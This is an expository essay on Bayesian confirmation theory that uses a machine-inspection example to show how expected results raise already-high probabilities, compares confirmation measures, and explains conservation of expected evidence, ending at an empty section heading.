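# How expected observations change confidence in hypotheses that are already probable

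## What does it mean for an observation to support a hypothesis?

Bayesian confirmation theory is the study of how observations should change a person's confidence in a hypothesis. Both philosophers and statisticians work on it. It is named after Thomas Bayes, a British clergyman whose essay on the doctrine of chances was published in 1764, after his death. Its practitioners, called Bayesians, measure confidence as a probability, from 0 for certainty that a claim is false to 1 for certainty that it is true.

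Introductions to the theory often begin with a surprising observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses the solar eclipse of 29 May 1919, when observers on Eddington's two expeditions found that the Sun bends light, as Einstein had predicted. The result astonished physicists and raised their confidence in general relativity a good deal. Most successful predictions are less surprising. Someone already thinks a hypothesis is probably true, the hypothesis predicts a result that nearly everyone expects anyway, and the result occurs. It seems that confidence ought to rise because the prediction came true, but it is hard to see what anyone has learned from a result they already expected.

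### A machine and its test

Suppose an inspector is checking a machine that is either sound or faulty. Based on its make and history, she gives the hypothesis that it is sound a probability of 0.90. This is her *prior probability*, the probability she gives the hypothesis before a particular observation. She is about to run a test that sound machines pass 99% of the time and faulty ones pass 50% of the time.

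Those two percentages are *likelihoods*. The likelihood of an observation under a hypothesis is the probability of the observation if that hypothesis is true, so a pass has likelihood 0.99 if the machine is sound and 0.50 if it is faulty. The two figures need not add up to 1, because each assumes a different hypothesis. The inspector instead wants to know how probable it is that the machine is sound, given that it has passed. This is the *posterior probability*, the probability of the hypothesis after taking the observation into account.

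People often confuse the probability of an observation given a hypothesis with the probability of the hypothesis given the observation, and the two can differ greatly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives an example from American mortality figures for 2000. Of the Americans who died that year, 57% were 75 or older, while about 8% of Americans in that age group died. The first figure is the likelihood of old age given death, and the second is the probability of death given old age. Converting one to the other requires knowing how common death and old age were in the whole population.

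We can work through the machine example by counting. We imagine 1,000 machines about which the inspector knows just what she knows about this one, and assume the results occur in exactly the proportions she expects.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 891 | 9 | 900 |
| Faulty | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 941 | 59 | 1,000 |

Before the test, then, she should give a pass a probability of 0.941. Once the machine has passed, only the first column matters. Of the 941 machines in that column, 891 are sound, so her confidence that the machine is sound rises from 0.90 to 891/941, or about 0.947.

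### Bayes' theorem in two forms

Bayes' theorem is the general rule behind this count. Write H for the hypothesis, E for the observation, and P(H | E) for the probability of H given E. Then

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E).

The proof is short. By definition P(H | E) is the probability that H and E are both true, divided by the probability of E. The probability that both are true is P(H) × P(E | H), which in the example is 0.90 × 0.99 = 0.891, the top left cell of the table. The denominator adds up the two ways in which E can come about:

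P(E) = P(H) × P(E | H) + P(not-H) × P(E | not-H).

Here that is 0.891 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.941.

The theorem only relates probabilities that a person holds at one time. Under a further principle, which Bayesians call conditionalization, a person who learns E and nothing else relevant should adopt P(H | E) as her new confidence in H. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of Bayesian epistemology describes this as zeroing and rescaling: set the probability of every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero, then scale up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1. After a pass, the inspector rules out the 59 machines that would have failed. These include 50 faulty machines, which are half of the faulty ones, and nine sound machines, which are one in a hundred of the sound ones. The remaining machines keep the same probabilities relative to one another.

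The second form of the theorem uses *odds*, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.90 is odds of 0.90/0.10, or 9 to 1. In this form the theorem reads

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor,

where the *Bayes factor* is P(E | H) / P(E | not-H), the likelihood of the observation if the hypothesis is true divided by its likelihood if the hypothesis is false. For a pass it is 0.99/0.50 = 1.98. The odds go from 9 to 1 to 17.82 to 1, and to turn odds back into a probability one divides them by themselves plus one: 17.82/18.82 is again about 0.947.

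Both forms give the same answer, but they treat the prior differently. P(E) depends on the prior, since an inspector who thinks the machine is probably faulty will also think a pass is less likely. The Bayes factor in this example depends only on how likely sound and faulty machines are to pass, so it measures what the test result contributes, separately from the inspector's prior.

### When an observation counts in favour

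An observation supports a hypothesis when it makes the hypothesis more probable. By the first form of the theorem, P(H | E) is greater than P(H) exactly when P(E | H) is greater than P(E). P(E) is an average of the two likelihoods, here 0.99 and 0.50, weighted by the prior probabilities, so P(E | H) exceeds it only when P(E | H) is the larger of the two. E therefore supports H if and only if E is more likely when H is true than when H is false. This requires a prior strictly between 0 and 1, because a person who is already certain about H stays certain after any observation to which she gave some probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the theorem calls this the weak likelihood principle and treats it as accepted even by statisticians who distrust priors and would measure evidence by likelihood ratios alone.

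A high likelihood under the hypothesis is neither sufficient nor necessary for support. If faulty machines also passed the test 99% of the time, the Bayes factor would be 1, and the inspector would learn nothing about the machine, however many times it passed. Skillful Reasoning's *Measuring the Strength of Evidence*, a page of an online textbook, imagines a historian who suspects that President Herbert Hoover hated horses and searches his memoirs for a passage against riding. She gives such a passage a probability of 0.1 if he hated horses and 0.001 if he did not. Finding one would multiply her odds that he hated horses by 100, even though it was unlikely under that hypothesis.

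Judging how strongly an observation supports a hypothesis therefore requires knowing how probable the observation would be if the hypothesis were false, as well as how probable it would be if the hypothesis were true. The probability if the hypothesis is false is usually harder to estimate. A machine can be faulty in many ways, some of which the test would detect and some not, and the figure of 0.50 is an average over all of them. Each way of being faulty is a *rival hypothesis*, one that cannot be true if the machine is sound. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes Bayesian reasoning as centred on the idea that evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors. On this view, a pass can raise the probability that the machine is sound only by lowering the probability of faults that the test would probably have detected.

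### Two senses of "confirm"

Philosophers usually say "confirm" where this account has said "support", but "confirm" has two meanings. Saying that a test confirmed that the machine is sound may mean that the result made this more probable, or that this is highly probable given the result. Rudolf Carnap separated the two meanings in the 1962 second edition of *Logical Foundations of Probability*. Fitelson explains in *Logical Foundations of Evidential Support* that Carnap used "firmness" for how probable the hypothesis is on the evidence, and "increase in firmness" for how much the new evidence raised that probability. Hájek and Joyce, in *Confirmation*, speak of absolute and incremental confirmation, and point out that an observation can provide either without the other. For example, a positive test for AIDS makes it more probable that the patient has the disease, but a false positive may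 still be the more likely explanation.

The mortality figures illustrate the same point. Learning that a randomly chosen American was 75 or older multiplies the odds that he or she died in 2000 by about ten, but raises the probability of death only from under 1% to about 8%. The probability that this person survived the year falls but remains above 90%. The statistician I. J. Good thought that nobody should say an observation confirms a hypothesis if it makes the hypothesis less probable, even if the hypothesis remains close to certain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation follows him.

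The difference between the absolute and incremental senses is not just verbal. The same entry discusses a case from the psychologist Robyn Dawes, in which a forensic psychiatrist assesses a father suspected of abusing his child. If the child reports abuse, the psychiatrist says this confirms the father's guilt. If the child does not, the psychiatrist says this also confirms it, because violence has frightened the child into denial. In the absolute sense, both claims can be true, because someone already nearly certain of guilt may remain so whatever the child says. In the incremental sense, the psychiatrist is mistaken, because if one answer raises the probability of guilt, the other must lower it.

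When a hypothesis is already probable, the two senses are especially easy to confuse. The inspector was 90% confident that the machine was sound before she tested it, and she is about 95% confident after it passes. The high final figure can make the test seem to provide more support than it did. That figure reflects all her evidence, most of which she had before the test, and the pass accounts only for the increase of about five percentage points.

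### Where the probabilities come from

On the usual Bayesian reading, these probabilities are degrees of belief, which describe how confident a person is and need not match any frequency in the world. A standard argument for making degrees of belief obey the rules of probability is that someone who breaks them can accept bets that together guarantee a loss. A person who is 75% confident of a claim and 30% confident of its denial will think it fair to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for one that returns $100 if it is false. If she buys both, she pays $105 and receives $100 whether or not the claim is true. Some philosophers dislike this psychological reading. Climenhaga, for one, argues that the probabilities in such reasoning are degrees of support, relations between propositions that hold whatever anyone thinks and that determine which degrees of belief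 are rational. The calculations are the same on either view.

Neither the theorem nor conditionalization supplies the prior. Suppose a birdwatcher sees a hundred ravens, all of them black. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey, whether she should become more or less confident that the next one will be black depends on how she distributed her confidence beforehand, and the two rules alone permit either. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the laws of probability. Objective Bayesians want further constraints, for instance that a person should spread her confidence evenly over certain possibilities unless she has a reason not to, and the dispute remains unsettled. So a colleague who gives the inspector's machine only a 0.50 chance of being sound can accept every figure about the test, multiply his even odds by the same 1.98, and end at about 0.66. The pass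 supports soundness for both him and the inspector, but they still disagree about how probable it is, and the theorem doesn't show which prior was right.

The likelihoods can also be a matter of judgment. For a factory test, records of past machines may be enough to estimate them. But for a large scientific theory or a forecast about society, an estimate of the observation's probability if the hypothesis is false may be little better than a guess, and the Bayes factor is then at least as uncertain.

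### Expected is not certain

An *expected result* is an observation that a person judged likely, but not certain, before it was made. The pass is an expected result because its probability was 0.941. If the inspector had been certain of a pass, she would have learned nothing from it. The overall probability of a pass can be 1 only if it is 1 for both sound and faulty machines, which makes the Bayes factor 1 and leaves the odds at 9 to 1.

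This consequence creates a difficulty for Bayesians called the problem of old evidence. The point in Mercury's orbit closest to the Sun slowly shifts, and Newtonian physics could not fully account for the rate. Astronomers had long known of the discrepancy when Einstein showed that general relativity gives the right figure, and physicists count this among the theory's early successes. Yet if they were already certain of the observed rate, its probability was 1, and it should have confirmed nothing. One reply is that physicists learned something else, that the theory entails this rate. Another is to ask how confident they would have been in the theory if they had not known about Mercury's motion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on confirmation records two objections to the first reply. One is that uncertainty about logic is hard to model, and the other is that Einstein's support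 surely came from Mercury's motion, not from a discovery about what his equations imply.

The inspector does not face this problem, because she fixed her 0.90 before the test. At that point the machine had a 0.059 chance of failing, and most machines that would fail are faulty. If she had already counted the pass as settled, she would have started at 0.947. She might still make a cruder version of the mistake by rounding "very likely" up to "certain" and deciding that her 0.90 already took the pass into account.

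So a person who expected the machine to pass should still learn from the result that it is not one of the faulty machines the test would have caught. The inspector was right to expect a pass, and seeing one should raise her confidence by a little under five percentage points, but the machine could still have a fault that the test missed.

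## How much can an expected result add to a high probability?

The inspector could not have gained much more confidence from the pass than she did. Her confidence was already 0.90, so it could rise by at most 0.10, and because she expected a pass, seeing one could not raise it by that much.

### Two ceilings on the posterior

A probability cannot exceed 1, so an observation can multiply a hypothesis's prior probability, P(H), by at most 1/P(H). A hypothesis with a prior of 0.01 can become at most 100 times as probable, one with a prior of 0.90 at most 1.111 times, and one with a prior of 0.95 at most 1.053 times.

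The probability of the result also sets a ceiling. Suppose the hypothesis entails the observation, which means that E must occur if H is true. Then P(E | H) is 1 and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayes' theorem points out, the theorem shortens to

P(H | E) = P(H) / P(E).

If H entails E, someone who gives H a probability of 0.95 and E a probability of 0.98 will raise the probability of H to 0.95/0.98, or about 0.969, after observing E. If a hypothesis entails two results, the less expected one raises its probability more. Crupi, Festa and Buttasi (2010), in *Towards a Grammar of Bayesian Confirmation*, call this a "surprise bonus". The probability of H can grow by a factor of at most 1/P(H), which takes it to 1. This happens only when P(E) equals P(H), because E then never occurs without H.

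Most hypotheses make a result likely without entailing it. P(E | H) is then below 1 and the posterior is below P(H)/P(E), so this fraction is an upper limit on the posterior of any hypothesis. For the inspector, the limit is 0.90/0.941, or 0.956, and her posterior was 0.947. The limit depends only on how confident she was that the machine was sound and how strongly she expected it to pass, so we can calculate it without knowing how often faulty machines pass.

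A similar calculation gives an upper limit on the Bayes factor. Christensen (1999), in *Measuring Confirmation*, considers a hypothesis with a prior of 0.75 and a result with a probability of 0.99. The Bayes factor is largest if the hypothesis entails the result. Then 0.75 of the 0.99 comes from cases where the hypothesis is true, and the other 0.24 from cases where it is false. The result therefore has a probability of 0.24/0.25 = 0.96 if the hypothesis is false, and the Bayes factor is only 1/0.96, about 1.04. With a prior of 0.9 and the same result probability, the limit rises to about 1.1.

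The Bayes factor has no such limit once the prior is as high as the probability of the result. A person who gives both H and E a probability of 0.99 might expect E only because she believes H. If E could not occur without H, E would have an infinite Bayes factor, even though observing it would raise her confidence in H by only 0.01. So an expected result can be strong evidence, provided that the person expects it because she believes the hypothesis.

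### The same test at different priors

The inspector's colleague, who began at 0.50, gained 16 points from the same pass that gave her fewer than five. To see how the gain depends on the prior, write p for the prior and L for the Bayes factor. The odds form of the theorem gives a posterior of Lp/(1 − p + Lp), and subtracting p leaves

gain = (L − 1) × p(1 − p) / (1 + (L − 1)p).

Because of the term p(1 − p), the gain shrinks towards zero as p approaches either 0 or 1. To find the peak, we ask how fast the posterior rises as the prior rises. Calculus gives the rate as L/(1 + (L − 1)p)². The gain keeps growing as long as this rate is above 1, and it starts to shrink when the rate drops below 1. Setting the rate equal to 1 gives 1 + (L − 1)p = √L, and therefore

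p = 1 / (1 + √L).

The gain is largest when the prior odds are 1 to √L, which the observation turns into √L to 1. The probability then rises from somewhat below one half to the same distance above it. For the machine test, √1.98 is about 1.41, so the gain peaks at a prior of 0.415, where a pass would add 0.169. A pass would add 0.047 at a prior of 0.90 and only 0.005 at 0.99.

Even a better test can add little to a probability that is already high. A result with a Bayes factor of 100 has its largest effect at a prior of 1/11, which it raises to 10/11. At a prior of 0.99, it adds less than 0.01, because a probability cannot exceed 1.

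When p is close to 1, the gain is approximately (1 − p) × (1 − 1/L), so the observation removes a fixed share, 1 − 1/L, of the remaining doubt. This share is a little under one half when the Bayes factor L is 1.98.

### Five passes in a row

Suppose the inspector runs the test four more times, and the machine passes every time. If the passes are independent, meaning that sound and faulty machines each keep their own pass rate whatever happened on earlier runs, each pass multiplies the odds that the machine is sound by 1.98. If the same faults escape the test every time, repeating it raises the odds much less.

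| Pass | Probability before | Probability after | Difference | Ratio | Logarithm of Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9000 | 0.9469 | 0.0469 | 1.052 | 0.683 |
| 2 | 0.9469 | 0.9724 | 0.0256 | 1.027 | 0.683 |
| 3 | 0.9724 | 0.9859 | 0.0134 | 1.014 | 0.683 |
| 4 | 0.9859 | 0.9928 | 0.0069 | 1.007 | 0.683 |
| 5 | 0.9928 | 0.9964 | 0.0035 | 1.004 | 0.683 |

Together the five passes multiply the odds by about 30 and raise the probability from 0.90 to about 0.996. The first pass accounts for nearly half of the increase in probability, and the fifth accounts for less than 4%.

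The fifth run of the test was no worse than the first. It added less because the inspector already knew the other four results when she read it. If she had received all five results in an unmarked stack, whichever she read first would have added 0.047 to the probability, and whichever she read last would have added 0.0035.

### Does a small rise mean weak evidence?

The last three columns of the table show *confirmation measures*, formulas for how strongly an observation supports a hypothesis. Carnap proposed the difference, P(H | E) − P(H), and John Maynard Keynes the ratio, P(H | E)/P(H). Good preferred the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which he called the weight of evidence. Taking the logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so five passes carry five times the weight of one. The first pass supports soundness about 13 times as strongly as the fifth by the difference measure, but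 equally strongly by Good's.

People argued about how to measure a change long before confirmation theory existed. Crupi and colleagues recount a dispute from the 1620s over a horse worth a hundred crowns, which one man had valued at ten and another at a thousand. A priest named Nozzolini thought the higher estimate was worse, because it was off by 900 crowns and the other by only 90. Galileo thought the two were equally bad, since each was wrong by a factor of ten.

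Philosophers have compared examples to decide whether a rise in probability should be measured by the difference or the ratio between the two probabilities. George Schlesinger imagined an inspection that raises an aircraft's chance of crashing from one in a billion to one in a hundred, and a change in the weather that raises a glider soldier's risk of death from 26% to 27%. The inspection seems far more important, but the two differences are about the same size, which favours the ratio. Elliott Sober compared a rise from 0.0001 to 0.001 with a rise from 0.1 to 0.9. The second rise seems much larger, but its ratio is 9 and the first's is 10, which favours the difference.

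José Zalabardo defended the Bayes factor, which he called the likelihood ratio, with medical examples. Suppose people with asthma wheeze as often as people with lung cancer lose weight, but people without asthma wheeze less often than people without lung cancer lose weight. He concluded that wheezing must support asthma more strongly than weight loss supports lung cancer. In *Confirmation, increase in probability, and partial discrimination*, Roche replied with a case in which measuring support by the Bayes factor seems wrong. One hypothesis starts at a probability of 0.99, with evidence that has a Bayes factor of 200,000. Another starts at about 0.05, with evidence that has a Bayes factor of 100,000. Both end close to 1. Measured by the Bayes factor, the first hypothesis received more support, although its probability rose by only about 0.01 and the other's rose by about 0.95.

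Roche thinks the Bayes factor measures something different, namely how well the evidence separates the hypothesis from its negation, and he does not conclude that it is a bad measure. A diagnostic test that gives false alarms for one healthy patient in twenty is better than one that gives them for one in ten, even if doctors use the better test on patients whose diagnosis is already nearly certain. Christensen is similarly relaxed about the choice between the difference and the ratio. He compares it to asking how much support a political candidate receives from an interest group, which could mean the dollar amount, the share of the candidate's funds, or how badly the candidate would do without the group's money.

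This seems right for the inspector's case. The Bayes factor shows that the fifth run was as good a test as the first, while the difference between her prior and posterior probabilities shows that her opinion should hardly have changed. A small rise in probability is a sign of weak evidence only when the prior left room for a large rise.

### Small gains and the chance of error

Going from 99% to 99.9% confidence adds less than one percentage point, but it cuts the chance of error from one in a hundred to one in a thousand. The odds rise from 99:1 to 999:1, which requires evidence with a Bayes factor of about 10.

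Haim Gaifman proposed a confirmation measure that tracks this change directly by dividing the prior probability that the hypothesis is false by the posterior probability that it is false. Festa and Cevolani (2017), in *Unfolding the Grammar of Bayesian Confirmation*, describe it as measuring how much the evidence reduces a hypothesis's improbability. The measure is 0.100/0.053, or 1.88, for the first pass and 1.97 for the fifth. It increases slightly with each pass, even though the gain in probability falls by more than nine tenths between the first and the fifth.

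Gaifman's measure and the ratio measure multiply to give the Bayes factor. The first pass multiplied the probability of soundness by 1.052 and divided the probability of a fault by 1.88, so its Bayes factor was 1.052 × 1.88, or 1.98. Almost all of the Bayes factor comes from the rise in a hypothesis's probability when the hypothesis is very improbable, and from the fall in the probability that it is false when it is very probable. A strong test of a probable hypothesis can therefore look weak to someone who looks only at the hypothesis's own probability.

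Whether the reduction matters depends on the decision. For a single machine, lowering the chance of a fault by 0.009 reduces the expected cost by 0.009 times the cost of a fault, whether the chance began at 0.01 or 0.50. That saves 90 cents if a fault costs $100, and $90,000 if it costs $10 million. The starting point matters more when many things must all go right. Suppose a plant works only if all 100 of its machines are sound, and faults are independent. If each machine is sound with probability 0.99, the plant has a 37% chance of working. Raising that probability to 0.999 raises the plant's chance to 90%, whereas raising it from 0.50 to 0.509 would leave the plant with practically no chance of working.

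### The Matthew effect

So far the gain from an observation has shrunk as the hypothesis became more probable. The philosopher Roberto Festa studied a pattern that seems to go the other way. Roche (2014), in *A Note on Confirmation and Matthew Properties*, sets it out using a quantity Q, which is P(E | H)/P(E), the factor by which assuming the hypothesis raises the probability of the observation. By Bayes' theorem the posterior is P(H) × Q, so the difference measure equals

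P(H) × (Q − 1).

If two hypotheses have the same Q greater than 1, the more probable one gains more probability. This is called the *Matthew effect*, after the verse in Matthew's Gospel that begins "unto every one that hath shall be given".

Suppose the machine has a 0.90 probability of being sound, and half of all faulty machines have a hidden fault, which the test misses so often that they pass 99% of the time, just as sound machines do. The other half have an obvious fault and pass only 1% of the time. On average, faulty machines still pass 50% of the time, so the probability of a pass is still 0.941. A pass multiplies the probabilities of soundness and of a hidden fault by the same factor, 1.052. Soundness rises from 0.90 to 0.947, and a hidden fault rises from 0.05 to 0.053. A pass was equally probable under both hypotheses, but the probability of soundness rose 18 times as much because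 it started 18 times as high.

The pass supports both hypotheses equally by the ratio measure, which therefore has no Matthew effect. The Bayes factor does have one, since it is 1.98 for soundness but only 1.05 for a hidden fault. Most machines without a hidden fault are sound and also pass, so a pass does little to separate machines with a hidden fault from the rest.

The Matthew effect is consistent with the earlier finding that gains shrink near certainty, because it compares different priors at the same Q, while that finding compared them at the same Bayes factor. A given Q corresponds to a different Bayes factor at each prior, as the following figures show for a Q of 1.05.

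| Prior | Gain when Q is 1.05 | Bayes factor needed for that Q | Gain when the Bayes factor is 1.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.010 | 1.06 | 0.131 |
| 0.50 | 0.025 | 1.11 | 0.164 |
| 0.90 | 0.045 | 1.91 | 0.047 |
| 0.95 | 0.048 | 21 | 0.024 |

When H is very probable, P(E | H) has most of the weight in the average that gives P(E), so it can exceed P(E) by 5% only if the observation is much less likely when H is false than when H is true. At a prior of 0.95, a 5% excess requires a Bayes factor of 21. Above a prior of about 0.952, it is impossible because multiplying the prior by 1.05 would give a probability greater than 1. At a fixed Q, the more probable hypothesis gains more because the evidence for it is stronger.

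Some philosophers think that if two hypotheses have the same Q, the less probable one should receive more support, which is called the *reverse Matthew effect*. Festa and Cevolani describe a measure with this property, 1/P(H) − 1/P(H | E), and connect it with Karl Popper's preference for improbable hypotheses, which are more informative. By this measure, the pass gives soundness a score of 0.05 and a hidden fault a score of 0.99.

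This would commit an inspector to the strange claim that a pass is much better evidence of a hidden fault than of a sound machine. Festa and Cevolani accept that such measures have surprising consequences. For example, when two hypotheses predict an observation equally well, their measure gives more support to the one whose negation predicted the observation better. They reply that intuitions about such principles are often unreliable, and Festa has argued that the reverse effect holds in some scientific settings. Roche (2018), in *Is there a place in Bayesian confirmation theory for the Reverse Matthew Effect?*, argues that the reverse effect conflicts with five ways of understanding what a confirmation measure measures, including increase in probability and separation of a hypothesis from its negation. A preference for bold hypotheses may be a good reason to test them first, but it is a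 weaker reason to say that a result supports them more than a safer rival that also predicts it.

### When the result is already certain

As the probability of a result approaches 1, the ceiling P(H)/P(E) falls toward the prior, so the result can add less. At exactly 1 it adds nothing, which is the problem of old evidence that Mercury's orbit illustrated. Avoiding complete certainty does not solve the problem. Christensen points out that if someone is 99.9999% sure of her evidence, it still supports almost nothing by the difference or ratio measure. He also notes that once someone is nearly certain of a hypothesis, nothing counts as significant evidence for it by the difference measure, however good her reasons were.

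One reply is to credit evidence with how much it raised a person's confidence when they first learned it. Christensen objects with the case of a walker who wonders whether deer live in a wood. He finds deer droppings and becomes nearly certain, then finds an antler, which hardly changes his confidence. The droppings and the antler now seem equally good evidence, but on this reply the droppings get nearly all the credit because he found them first.

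Christensen's own proposal is to compare how probable the hypothesis is if the evidence is true with how probable it is if the evidence is false:

P(H | E) − P(H | not-E).

For the inspector's first test, Christensen's measure is her confidence in soundness after a pass, 0.947, minus her confidence after a fail, 0.153, which is 0.794. Suppose she hasn't seen the result, but a reliable colleague tells her that the machine passed, and she becomes 99.9% sure of it. Her confidence in soundness rises to 0.946. Seeing the result sheet would add less than 0.001, so by the difference measure the pass now provides almost no support. Christensen's measure is still 0.794, because the colleague's report changed how likely she thinks a pass is, but not how confident in soundness she would be after a pass or a fail. His measure therefore includes the support the pass already gives her, as well as any it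 could still add.

Christensen describes limits to his proposal. In standard probability theory P(H | not-E) is undefined when E has probability 1, so he restricts the measure to evidence that is less than certain. A more serious difficulty is that other evidence can reduce the support a finding provides. Once the walker has found the droppings, deer are very probable with or without an antler, so the measure is low for the antler. After he has found both, it is low for each of them. In the machine test, the measure likewise falls from 0.794 for the first pass to 0.26 for the fifth.

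Christensen traces this to a distinction that people draw when they judge evidence. They treat some of what they know as background, such as the fact that deer shed antlers, and some as specific evidence, which they can set aside while judging another piece. A person's present degrees of belief don't show which is which, so he argues that no measure based on them alone can match ordinary judgments of support. He offers his own measure as a tool for understanding those judgments and doesn't claim that it is the correct account. The inspector therefore has to decide what to count as background before she can say how strongly the fifth pass supports soundness. If she includes the first four passes, the fifth raises the probability of soundness by 0.0035. If she sets them aside, the fifth raises it from 0.90 to 0.947, as the first did.

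## Can you rationally expect to grow more confident?

The inspector is 0.90 confident that the machine is sound. It has a 94.1% chance of passing her first test, and a pass would raise her confidence to 0.947, so she will probably be more confident after the test than she is now. She still shouldn't raise her confidence before the test, because a fail would lower it to about 0.15, and the average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.90.

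She shouldn't, because the machine may fail. Of every thousand machines, 59 would fail, and only nine of those are sound, so a fail would cut her confidence to 9/59, or 0.153. That drop of 0.747 is about 16 times as large as the rise a pass would bring, but a pass is about 16 times as likely, so on average her confidence doesn't change.

### The average of the possible posteriors

*Conservation of expected evidence* is the theorem that this balance always holds. If a person takes every posterior she might reach and weights each by how likely she thinks it is, the average equals her prior. The proof is short. Either E occurs or it doesn't, so

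P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not-E).

Rewriting each term with the definition of conditional probability gives

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not-E) × P(H | not-E).

For the machine, the two terms are 0.891 and 0.009, which add up to 0.90. The same argument applies to tests with many possible results and to series of tests.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, gave the theorem this name in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). He begins with Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers took a wicked life as proof of a woman's guilt, but they took a good life as proof too, because they said witches try to appear virtuous. They made the same mistake as the psychiatrist who took both a child's report of abuse and a child's denial as confirmation. Yudkowsky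 concludes that a person can look for evidence to test a theory but not to confirm it, because she cannot expect any plan of investigation to raise her confidence on average.

Suppose the inspector wants to be more confident and can choose among three tests. Sound machines pass each test 99% of the time, but the tests differ in how often faulty machines pass.

| Faulty machines that pass | Chance of a pass | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a fail | Average |
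|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.981 | 0.908 | 0.474 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.941 | 0.947 | 0.153 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.901 | 0.989 | 0.091 | 0.90 |

The most lenient test will almost certainly raise her confidence, but by less than one percentage point. The strictest test could raise it to 0.989, but a failure is about five times as likely as on the lenient test. She has good reason to prefer the strictest test, since she will learn more about the machine from it, but she has no reason to expect it to raise her confidence more on average.

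She can't get around the theorem by arranging to hear only good news either. Suppose an assistant runs the standard test, never reports a fail, and forgets to report half of the passes. A report still raises her confidence to 0.947. If he says nothing, the machine may have failed or he may have forgotten, and her confidence should fall to about 0.858. Silence is slightly more likely than a report, and the average weighted by their probabilities is again 0.90. Abram Demski's *Mistakes with Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2019) makes the general point that an observation is balanced by its absence, which need not be an observation of the opposite. His example is checking whether he is awake. He thinks this check is reliable even though it never shows that he is dreaming, because he hardly ever manages to do it in a dream.

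The theorem concerns the average posterior a person calculates from her own probabilities, before she knows the truth. If the machine is sound, it will pass 99% of the time, and her average posterior will be 0.939. If it is faulty, her average posterior will be 0.550. So she should expect evidence to move her towards the truth on average, whichever way that is. But since she thinks the machine has a 0.90 chance of being sound, her expected posterior across both cases is still 0.90. If she later learns that the machine was sound, she will often find that her confidence rose steadily, although she could not have counted on this at the start.

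### Should beliefs follow a random walk?

Conservation of expected evidence is easy to confuse with the claim that nobody should be able to predict which way her beliefs will move. Commenting in a Facebook post on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, Yudkowsky wrote that being a slightly better Bayesian means watching other people update slowly in predictable directions. The better Bayesian made the same update years earlier, and her own beliefs now follow a "random epistemic walk". In the simplest random walk, each step is as likely to go up as down. Alignment Forum's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a reference page on the theorem, similarly advises anyone who can foresee the direction of an update to make it now.

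Taken literally, this advice would have the inspector move her confidence to 0.947 before the test. Demski calls this a mistake and gives the example of someone who already mostly believes a universal law. At any moment they might see a counterexample, which would reduce their confidence to zero. If they don't, their confidence should rise a little. Their chance of seeing no counterexample is at least as high as their confidence in the law, so the more they believe it, the more certain they should be that their next update will be upwards. A belief is equally likely to move either way only in special cases, for instance if it starts at 0.50 and the evidence is equally likely to favour either side by the same amount.

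Forecasting supplies less extreme cases. In January 2022, Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of winning re-election as president of France. Suppose a forecaster agrees and expects the next relevant news to move her to either 63% or 54%. For these to average 60%, good news for Macron must be twice as likely as bad news. This makes sense, because a candidate who will probably win will probably also do well in the polls along the way. If he wins, her forecast may rise in a long series of small steps. She took into account at the start that good news was likely but not certain, so she still learns something each time it arrives.

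Forecasts of whether something will happen by a given date often drift in a similar way as time runs out. Confidence can also drift upwards. *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes someone who expects either a catastrophe caused by AI or, at some unpredictable time, a solution that prevents it. Each month without a solution makes her slightly more worried, and a convincing solution would make her much less worried. She can't jump to the end of this trend, because she doesn't know it will continue.

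These cases refute the literal claim, but Yudkowsky's remark has some merit. Many people do update too slowly, and a sluggish forecaster's beliefs will drift in a predictable direction more often than a good forecaster's. One defender guessed that the drift seen on Metaculus was about twice as likely if forecasters were sluggish as if they were not, though he admitted that he had made the figure up. If he is right, someone who gave sluggishness a probability of one half before seeing the drift should raise it to two thirds, so drift is some evidence of a fault but far from proof.

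A better check uses many questions. If a forecaster is good, about 80% of the events to which she gives a probability of 0.80 should happen, whether 0.80 was her first forecast or her tenth. If she updates too little on new evidence, her first forecasts may pass this check while her later ones are too cautious.

Being ahead of other people is not a reliable sign of skill either. Suppose a crowd correctly gives each of ten events a probability of 0.90, one person gives each of them 0.99, and nine of the ten happen. In those nine cases, the crowd moves towards his forecast as the evidence comes in, so he seems to have known the outcome earlier. But his forecasts are worse overall, because their average squared distance from the outcomes, a standard measure of error, is 0.098, compared with 0.090 for the crowd.

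Even when a steady trend reveals a mistake, the right correction may be to move back toward an earlier level of confidence. A comment on *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes someone who hears one person after another announce that they now believe a claim, and who becomes slightly more confident each time. If these people all rely on the same piece of evidence, she is counting it several times and may already be too confident. Moving to where the trend seems to be heading would then make her error worse.

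In some cases, though, a person should update before the evidence arrives. Yudkowsky has also said that he sometimes learned about a subject and then realised that almost any specific fact would have moved him in the same direction. *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* (2022) argues that this is an application of his theorem, although it sounds like a violation. If the average of the possible posteriors is higher than the prior, the prior is too low and should rise now.

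Suppose a builder says she has a 70% chance of finishing a project on time. She also says that she has a 90% chance of meeting some setback, that any setback would reduce her chance of finishing on time to 40%, and that without one the chance would be 95%. The average of those two chances, weighted by how likely each case is, is 45.5%, so her figures are inconsistent with her estimate of 70%. The theorem doesn't show which figure is wrong, but she doesn't need to wait for a setback to correct it.

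### How far can confidence move?

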